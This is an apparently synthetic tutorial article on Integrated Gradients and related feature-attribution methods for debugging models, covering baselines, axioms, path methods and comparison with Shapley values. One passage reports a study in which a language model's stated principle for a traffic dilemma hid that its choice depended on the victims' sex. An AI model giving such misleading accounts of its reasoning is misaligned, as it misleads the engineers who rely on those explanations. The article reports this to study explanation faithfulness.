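# Integrated Gradients and other feature attribution methods, and their use in debugging models

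## What an attribution is and what a debugger wants from it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each component of the input contributed to it. The scores can show, for example, which pixels of an eye scan led a network to report disease, or which entry in a loan application raised the estimated risk. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), one of the best-known methods for computing these scores.

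*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Among organisations that already used explanations, feature attribution was the most common kind, and the usual reader was a machine-learning engineer debugging the model. Customers and patients rarely saw the explanations. The sample is small and draws heavily on members of one industry partnership, but the findings make debugging the natural use to judge attributions by.

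### From coefficients to gradients

Here, a model is a function that takes in features and outputs a number. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. Many models output several numbers (an image classifier outputs one for each class), so the user first has to choose which one to explain, called the target output.

A linear model's predictions are easy to explain. Suppose a lender computes a risk score as 1, plus 0.5 for each missed payment, minus 0.02 for each thousand dollars of yearly income. An applicant with four missed payments and an income of $50,000 gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value shows that missed payments added 2 to the score and income subtracted 1. Together with the constant of 1, these products account for the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people who work with linear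 models regularly use such products to debug predictions.

A neural network's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each feature changes slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients and is the same for every input. In a neural network it varies from input to input, so a feature has no single coefficient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a first-order Taylor expansion to relate the two cases. For images I close to a given image I₀, the score for a class is roughly w·I + b, where w is the gradient at I₀. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with coefficients w near I₀, which makes multiplying each feature's value by its gradient look like a reasonable explanation.

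The trouble is that the approximation holds only nearby. Sundararajan and colleagues give a tiny counterexample with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, and gradient times value gives x a score of zero. But x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, so it should get all the credit.

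This flattening is called saturation. It also occurs when a classifier is already almost certain of its answer, because a little more evidence hardly changes the output. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) noted in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that their gradient explanations shrink to zero where the predicted probability is flat. IG avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a reference input to the actual one, which includes the stretch where the output was still rising.

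### Compared with what?

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) defines attribution using a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a second input x′ called the baseline. An attribution of the prediction at x relative to x′ is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). This definition leaves "contribution" undefined, so each attribution method uses its own rule to calculate it.

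The baseline is necessary because assigning blame requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people hold something responsible for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. A network generally can't run with a pixel missing, so some input has to represent absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image.

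The loan example already used a baseline. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and no income, which is an odd comparison. Suppose we instead compare the applicant with an average applicant, who has one missed payment and earns $60,000.

| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant | Average applicant | Score against zero | Score against the average |
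| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Income (thousands) | −0.02 | 50 | 60 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sum of scores | | | | +1.0 | +1.7 |

The model, the applicant and the prediction are the same in both columns, yet income lowers the risk in one and raises it in the other. Both are correct. An income of $50,000 is better than nothing and worse than average. (The last column follows the formula that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give for linear models, coefficient times the distance from the mean.)

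Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that we can ask how far a feature is responsible for an output only after specifying a baseline, meaning what the input should have been instead. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the average input, samples from the training data or a blurred copy of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. An engineer who receives a heat map, a picture of the scores laid over the input, can't fully interpret it without knowing the baseline.

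### Neighbouring ideas

An attribution is a post-hoc explanation, computed from a trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for such simple models. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. She also objects that adding an explanation to an opaque model leaves the engineer to troubleshoot both.

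Rudin's case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about the same. She grants that deep learning brought major gains for images, but the objection about troubleshooting still applies to images and to IG. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that a model's errors are hard to separate from an attribution method's errors, which is why they argued for their method from axioms instead of tests. Even an accurate heat map can be uninformative. Rudin shows two maps of one photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

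Attributions also differ from causal claims about the world. A model's input features cause its output because the computer calculates the output from them, and Janzing and colleagues stress that this is the only causal relation at issue. Outside the computer, causation may well run in the opposite direction. For example, arthritis changes how a knee looks on an X-ray, whereas a model uses the X-ray's pixels to predict arthritis.

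Some methods blur this line. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be switched on. One version gave body mass index a score of zero. Another, which takes account of correlations between features, gave it part of the credit, although the model had never received it. Chen and colleagues call the first version true to the model and the second true to the data, and think each has its uses. A biologist hunting for genes that matter may prefer the second. Someone debugging will nearly always want the first, because changing a feature that the model never reads can't change its output. (The exception is a hunt for proxies, where the correlated version can hint that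 a model has rebuilt a sensitive attribute from the others.)

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. IG applies a fixed formula to the model's function, whereas a self-explanation is more output from the same model. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that such text reflects real introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as the answer and without access to that process.

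Models' explanations of their own answers can still help predict their behavior to some extent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helped a second model predict how the first would answer a slightly altered question. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations written by other, sometimes stronger, models. However, 5 to 15 percent were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. An engineer who believed the stated principle would have missed that the answer depended on the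 victims' sex.

### What debugging a model means

Ordinary software often crashes and points to a line of code, whereas a faulty model usually does neither. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines model debugging as diagnosing and fixing a model's errors, and a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. Because the definition includes learned associations, a model with excellent test results can still have a bug, for instance when the test data share a flaw with the training data.

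They sort faults by where they enter:

- The training data. If every bird in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, the network can learn to treat sky as the mark of a bird.
- The model's parameters. A slip in the code can re-initialise some of the weights, which puts part of a trained network back to random numbers.
- The inputs at test time. A network may have learned from pixel values between 0 and 1 and then, in use, receive values between 0 and 255.

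Each kind of fault needs a different repair (new data, corrected code or a corrected input pipeline), so it helps a great deal to know which kind one has. Adebayo and colleagues based their experiments on this classification and planted faults of each kind. They admit that it covers only standard supervised learning and that faults with several causes may not fit it neatly.

With a suspect model in hand, an engineer may want an attribution to answer any of these:

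- Did the model use this feature?
- What would happen to the output if the feature changed?
- Is the model relying on something it should not?
- Can the model be released?

Of these, a score comes closest to measuring whether the model used a feature. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the output can depend on a feature even when IG or a similar method gives it a score of zero.

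A refused borrower wants to know whether a better credit score would help. An attribution describes how the model's output differs between a baseline and the current application, which doesn't show how the output would change with a better credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of models, someone who has only the attributions may predict the effect of such a change no better than by guessing. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

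Judging whether a model relies on something it shouldn't takes some knowledge from outside the model. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network for spotting knee arthritis in X-rays. Unknown to her, it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease, and recognizing this takes medical knowledge. If she already suspects the tag, she can check whether it gets high scores in X-rays that contain it. If she suspects nothing, which is more realistic, she has the much harder job of noticing something odd in heat maps of images that may not contain the tag at all.

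Whether to release a model is the widest question, and a single attribution covers only one prediction. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed also mostly had questions about more than one prediction: why a model does badly on certain inputs, where in the input space its performance drops, and which features they could do without. Answering these with attributions means collecting many of them and looking for a pattern. People still use attributions to decide on release, and Adebayo and colleagues built their 2020 user study around that decision, asking participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), which proposes a relative of IG, offers its method as an analysis tool and explicitly not as a certificate of reliability, because a biased or unreliable model can produce plausible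 scores.

### From gradient maps to doubts

In 2009 Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions of any classifier, and tried it on the toxicity of drug compounds. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up parts of an image to see which ones the classification depended on, and Simonyan and colleagues drew gradient maps for a large image network with one backward pass per picture. Competing methods followed between 2014 and 2017, including guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP, each with its own rule for dividing the credit. In the 2017 IG paper, Sundararajan and colleagues said their method could help debug networks and gave a real example. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in the architecture.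 Their conclusion was more cautious, and left open how features interact and what logic the network follows. Later work raised doubts. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants judged models mainly by their predictions, even when shown attributions. The 2022 study found the methods it tested ineffective for people who did not know which spurious signal to look for, and the impossibility theorems appeared in the same year. In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP, IG and simpler scores with the effects of intervening directly on a language model's internal features, and found that agreement among the methods was not evidence that they matched those effects.

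## How Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among the input features

### The formula

IG averages the gradient over the whole way from baseline to input, so saturation at the input doesn't hide an earlier rise in the output. For a network F with many features, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α increases from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes, and the integral averages that rate over the line. The feature's score is this average multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its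 values in the input and the baseline.

In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the point on the line is 2α. The gradient there is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2, and

IG = (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1

which is the full rise in the output. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, and IG reduces to the coefficient times the distance from the baseline, as in the loan example. The formula also implies that a feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, whatever the network does with it.

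The scores always add up to the change in the output, and the proof takes three lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output as a function of the position on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of one term per feature:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each term on the right into IGᵢ. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is F(x) − F(x′). The IGᵢ therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

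The proof that IG's scores add up to the change in output needs conditions on F, because networks built from ReLUs have kinks where no derivative exists. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it is enough for F to be continuous and to have a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that it isn't. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give a score of 0 for a rise of 1. Their corrected proof requires that the output never change by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for common networks, and that the derivative exist at almost every point of the line itself. The second condition fails even for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂), because the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs exactly along the kink and IG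 has no value there.

### Six axioms

Completeness is one of six properties that Sundararajan and colleagues use to justify the method. In the table, Aᵢ(F) is the score that an attribution method gives feature i of network F, for a fixed input x and baseline x′.

| Axiom | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (a) | x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′) | Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere | Aᵢ(F) = 0 |
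| Implementation invariance | F(z) = G(z) for every input z | Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) for every i |
| Linearity | H = aF + bG | Aᵢ(H) = a·Aᵢ(F) + b·Aᵢ(G) |
| Completeness | (always) | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ, x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ | Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) |

Sensitivity (a) means that if only one feature changed and the output changed too, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the saturation example. An engineer who relied on it to find the cause of a wrong prediction would rule out the one feature responsible.

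Sensitivity (b) requires that a feature the function ignores score zero. A method without this property could highlight a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray even though the model never uses the tag, and an engineer might then collect new training data to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

Implementation invariance means that the scores depend only on what the network computes, however someone has wired it. Networks usually have more parameters than they need, so two training runs can end with different weights and the same function. If the heat maps then differed, an engineer would go looking for a change in behavior that never took place. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small pair of networks to test this on:

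- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They look different inside but agree on every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both. It has to, since the formula uses only the gradient of F, and equal functions have equal gradients. (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the rival methods, give the two networks different scores.)

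Linearity matters when someone combines models, as in the voting ensembles that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) mentions. If a lender averages the risk scores of two models, linearity guarantees that the attribution for the average is the average of their attributions. An engineer who sees too much weight on a postcode can then work out which model it came from. Without linearity, the average could look biased even if both models looked harmless.

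Completeness lets each score be read as an amount of the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. They found that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 percent of the prediction score, while all other pairs together contributed −3 percent. These percentages make sense only if the contributions add up to the total. Otherwise, some of the output isn't assigned to any feature, and an engineer can't tell whether a low score reflects a small effect or an error in how the method divided the output.

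The symmetry axiom requires that interchangeable features with the same values receive the same score. Suppose a model adds the readings of two sensors and applies a sigmoid, and both sensors read 1 against a baseline of 0. If one sensor scored higher, someone would probably check it, though the model treats the two alike.

### Paths and shared costs

IG satisfies all six axioms (where its integral exists), but this doesn't yet explain why the line should be straight. One could also go from a black image to a photograph by brightening the left half first and then the right. Any such route γ, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, defines what Sundararajan and colleagues call a path method:

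Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γ′ᵢ(α) dα

At each point on the path, this multiplies the slope in feature i by the rate at which feature i is changing, then adds up the results. The proof of completeness works for every path, as do the arguments for linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). A path is monotone if no feature both increases and decreases along it.

The choice of path can change the scores completely. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path in the unit square, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so each feature gets 1/2. A path that follows the bottom edge and then the right-hand side has no area under it, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. This happens because x₁ changes only while x₂ is 0, so changing x₁ has no effect on the product.

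Economists knew these formulas long before they were applied to neural networks. Suppose several departments share a telephone system. Department i demands an amount xᵢ, and the company must divide the total cost, F(x), among the departments. One method goes back to Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book on games with a continuum of players. All the demands grow together from zero in fixed proportion, and the company charges each department its marginal cost at every moment. Each department's total charge is its IG attribution with a baseline of zero. Billera, Heath and Raanan developed a pricing mechanism from the same theory, according to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004).

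The Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the prediction differently, because each feature changes from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. Each order of switching the features on is also a path from the baseline to the input, along the edges of the box that has these two points at opposite corners. With n features, there are n! such paths.

The Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value are closely related. If we split each feature's movement into many small steps and take all the features' steps in random order, the path gets closer to the diagonal as the steps get smaller. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) justifies its method with a corresponding theorem that, for well-behaved games, the Shapley values of ever finer divisions converge to the Aumann–Shapley value.

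Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that any cost-sharing rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) is a weighted average of monotone path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks, and claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy those axioms together with implementation invariance.

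They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If every feature goes from 0 to 1 along a path that isn't straight, some feature i must be ahead of another feature j during some stage. One can construct a function that equals the product of the two (up to a shift) during that stage and is flat before and after it. The two features are interchangeable in this function and have the same start and end values, so symmetry requires equal scores. But each feature's score is the area on one side of the path when the two are plotted against each other, and these areas are unequal. Any path on which one feature gets ahead of another therefore breaks symmetry, which leaves only the straight line.

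### Where IG and the Shapley value disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues themselves noted one exception, which is that the Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms if a method may average over several paths. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

For IG, the points on the line are (α, 3α). The first feature is always the smaller one, so the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂ along the whole line. The scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 3 × 0 = 0 for x₂.

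The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. If x₁ is switched on first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ is credited with then raising it to 1. If x₂ is switched on first, the output stays at min(0, 3) = 0, and x₁ is credited with the increase. Each feature therefore gets an average of 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either IG's scores of 1 and 0 or the equal split. For example, a workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. Another frame would allow a second bicycle, while another pair of wheels would add nothing, which fits IG's scores of 1 for the frame and 0 for the wheels. But without any wheels the workshop couldn't build a bicycle at all, which fits the equal split. IG's score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the wheels don't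 matter.

In the same example, IG still gives everything to x₁ at (1, 1.01) but gives everything to x₂ at (1.01, 1), although the inputs are nearly the same and the output is 1 in both cases. The Shapley value stays at 1/2 for each feature. Lundstrom and colleagues show more generally that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast IG scores change as the input changes. They prove that there is a limit if the gradient changes smoothly.

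For x₁ · x₂² at the input (1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0), the slope in x₁ is x₂² and the slope in x₂ is 2x₁x₂. Both features equal α on the line, so the slopes are α² and 2α². Their averages, 1/3 and 2/3, are the IG scores. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the product stays at 0 until both features have changed from 0 to 1, in either order.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the general rule for a function that is a product of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features that appear. They consider the equal split naive. For example, if the function is x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, the baseline is zero and both features equal 2, the output is 2¹⁰¹. IG attributes 100/101 of this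 to x₁, since x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors, and they think this looks fair.

IG's split of x₁ · x₂² looks fair, but it depends on how the data record the second feature. Suppose the table stores z = x₂² in place of x₂. The model x₁ · z makes the same predictions as x₁ · x₂², but IG now gives 1/2 to each feature. The Shapley value gives 1/2 under both encodings, because it only uses the model's outputs at inputs where each feature takes either its baseline or its actual value. Analysts routinely store the logarithm of an income or a dose, so two teams with equivalent models could get different IG scores just because one of them took logs.

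So neither division is right in the abstract. IG describes how the output builds up as all the features grow together, while the Shapley value describes what happens when features are either fully on or fully off. The two agree exactly when the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features, and can differ when the interactions are more complicated. The difference between gradual and on-or-off changes also explains how both methods can have a uniqueness theorem. Sarpong and Commey compare the two systems of axioms, and many axioms in one have a counterpart in the other. But Shapley's theorem concerns a function defined only on sets of players, so a player can't be partly included.

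Sundararajan and colleagues also had practical reasons to prefer IG to the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched from baseline to input in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. IG needs a few hundred gradient evaluations at most. They also suspected that the Shapley value's mixtures of input and baseline could look very different from the training data and so produce artifacts.

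### Two gaps in the uniqueness argument

The original argument was that only path methods satisfy the axioms, and that among these, only the one with a straight path preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to have gaps.

Lundstrom and colleagues found a problem with applying Friedman's cost-sharing theorem to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the total cost never falls when someone demands more, so its functions are non-decreasing and its cost shares can't be negative. A network's output can rise or fall as an input increases, so attributions have to allow negative scores. Allowing them admits methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

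Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only x₁ has changed, and the output is 0 at both ends. Now take a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0 and nobody scores.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1. The output rises by 1, and x₁ scores 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls back while x₁ is 1. The output falls by 1, and x₂ scores −1.

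The scores are (1, −1). They add up to 0, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. But no average of monotone paths could produce these scores, because this function never gives a negative score along a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The version of the claim that Sundararajan and colleagues took from Friedman is therefore false. The scores are also absurd as an explanation, since x₂ gets −1 even though it didn't change.

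Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output. The detour breaks this rule. With this axiom, Friedman's conclusion also holds for networks, and every method that satisfies the axioms is an average of monotone path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues did not settle whether the original axioms alone guarantee that a method is an average of path methods if the paths can include detours.

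Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. It doesn't apply, for example, if one pixel goes from 0 to 0.3 and another from 0 to 0.7. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by following the straight line when features match in both values and any path when they don't.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple path of this type:

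γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

On the bent path, features that move the same distance move in step, so symmetry holds, but features that move different distances do not stay in step. For example, the function x₁x₂ outputs 2 at the input (1, 2), and the baseline is (0, 0). The straight line gives each feature a score of 1. The bent path, where x₁ moves as t and x₂ as 2t⁴, gives them scores of 0.4 and 1.6. Both methods satisfy all six axioms.

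Lerma and Lucas admit that their own counterexample, a similar curve, is artificial, and they see no reason to give up straight lines. But the gap allows practical methods that the original theorem would have ruled out. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise in the heat map, and it includes a proof that any path preserves symmetry if it keeps interchangeable features equal at every point.

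Lundstrom and Razaviyayn strengthened the symmetry axiom, but found that a path other than the straight one still satisfied it. Adding affine scale invariance, an axiom about units, rules out the alternatives. It requires the scores to stay the same if someone converts a feature from, say, Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. The bent path violates this axiom because measuring x₂ in units twice as large, so that its value is 1 instead of 2, changes the scores from 0.4 and 1.6 to 1 and 1.

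With this axiom, the path has to be a straight line. Any problem in which all the features change can be rescaled so that each one goes from 0 to 1. All the features then have the same starting and ending values, so symmetry applies to every pair and the path has to be the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal but keeps it straight.

### What mathematicians have now proved

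The axioms in the original paper don't single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several corrected versions:

| A method that satisfies these conditions | must be |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity | an average of monotone path methods |
| Uses a single monotone path; symmetry, affine scale invariance | IG |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | IG |
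| Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity | IG |
| Divides products of powers by their exponents; continuity under Taylor approximation | IG |

The first four rows cover networks with ReLU and max functions wherever the scores exist. For these networks, the fourth row requires either slightly rewording the monotonicity axiom or adding non-decreasing positivity. The last row covers only smooth (analytic) functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that, under mild conditions, the IG scores of smoothed copies of a ReLU network converge to those of the network itself, so the kinks are not a serious problem.

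The second row excludes the Shapley value only by requiring a single path, which mostly reduces computation and has little to do with which explanation is better. The third and fourth rows exclude it on principle, so the case for IG over the Shapley value depends on whether one accepts proportionality or symmetric monotonicity.

The proportionality axiom requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For example, a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), outputs 1 at the input (1, 2). The neuron is active for the last third of the straight line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3, in proportion to the inputs. Neither feature can activate the neuron on its own, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, which violates the axiom.

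Proportional shares seem obviously fair when investors put dollars into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems to suit that case better than machine learning. One could defend it for the pixels of an image, which all have the same unit, but it is harder to defend for a table that contains ages and incomes, because adding those features together makes no sense.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is never more sensitive to feature i than to feature j anywhere between baseline and input, then i's score per unit of change is no higher than j's. This must also hold when the two features belong to different models. In the neuron above, the output is equally sensitive to both features everywhere, so the axiom requires equal scores per unit. IG gives each feature 1/3, whereas the Shapley value gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂. This axiom is probably the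 best argument for IG if scores are supposed to reflect the model's sensitivity, but it is much less compelling if they are supposed to show what would happen if a feature were absent.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. No cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property, and they think the same may be true of attribution. In their view, the less common axioms indicate when IG is preferable, and other contexts may call for axioms that rule it out.

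Recent work focuses mostly on the choice of path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a given smooth path, a set of axioms determines the path-method formula, so only the path is left to choose. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) argue that straight lines can produce flawed attributions, and replace them with geodesics, which are the shortest paths under a different measure of distance. This change preserves completeness, which holds for every path, but may not preserve linearity. If the path depends on the model, the path for an average of two models may differ from both of theirs, so an engineer can't rely on splitting an ensemble's attribution into those of its members.

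## Choosing the output, the baseline and the number of steps

Before computing IG, an engineer has to choose the target output and the baseline. The integral rarely has a closed form, so the engineer also has to choose how to approximate it with a sum. Each of these choices can change the scores.

### Which number to explain

An image classifier first computes a score for each class, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

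p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The target output can be the score z_c of class c, its probability p_c, or the difference between the scores of two classes.

Suppose a toy classifier tells huskies from wolves using two features. The feature x₁ is 1 if the animal has pointed ears, and x₂ is 1 if it has blue eyes. The husky score is 2x₁ + x₂ and the wolf score is 2x₁. For an animal with both features and a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives:

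| Target output | Pointed ears | Blue eyes | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky score | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Husky score minus wolf score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of husky | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The ears raise the husky and wolf scores equally, so they have no effect on which class wins, although the first row alone makes them look decisive. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the general point that if a feature raises every class score at the same rate, its gradient can be arbitrarily large before the softmax but is zero after it. Two networks can give the same probabilities around an input and have very different pre-softmax maps, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

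Probabilities have their own drawback, because the softmax adds saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) show in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that, ignoring the other classes' scores, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the class score multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. So if p ends up close to 1, IG for a probability gives most weight to the part of the path where p is still far from both 0 and 1.

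Some evidence favors scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on integration did better when they explained class scores than when they explained probabilities. It also found that the literature often doesn't make clear which of the two a method explains.

For debugging a wrong prediction, the best output to attribute is probably the difference between the predicted class's score and the correct class's score. The engineer wants to know why the network chose "wolf" over "husky", and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. By linearity, the attribution of the difference is the difference between the two classes' attributions.

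Models that predict quantities instead of classes require a similar choice. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos. One input ranked as the most important when scores were combined across the outputs, but largely because of its effect on a single output, which the combined scores did not show. Engineers working with large weather models often explain a sum or regional average of the outputs to save computation, and could miss such details.

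### A feature that matches the baseline scores zero

IG multiplies each feature's attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, even if the model depends on it. Suppose the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ takes a two-pixel image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the first pixel is black and the second is white, the output is 1. With an all-black baseline, IG attributes all of that output to the second pixel and none to the first, although the first has the larger weight.

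| Baseline | Output at baseline | x₁ (black pixel) | x₂ (white pixel) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| White (1, 1) | 4 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The first pixel gets zero attribution with a black baseline, although the model is three times as sensitive to it as to the second. If the baseline is white instead, the first pixel is the only one with a nonzero attribution, because being black rather than white lowers the output by 3.

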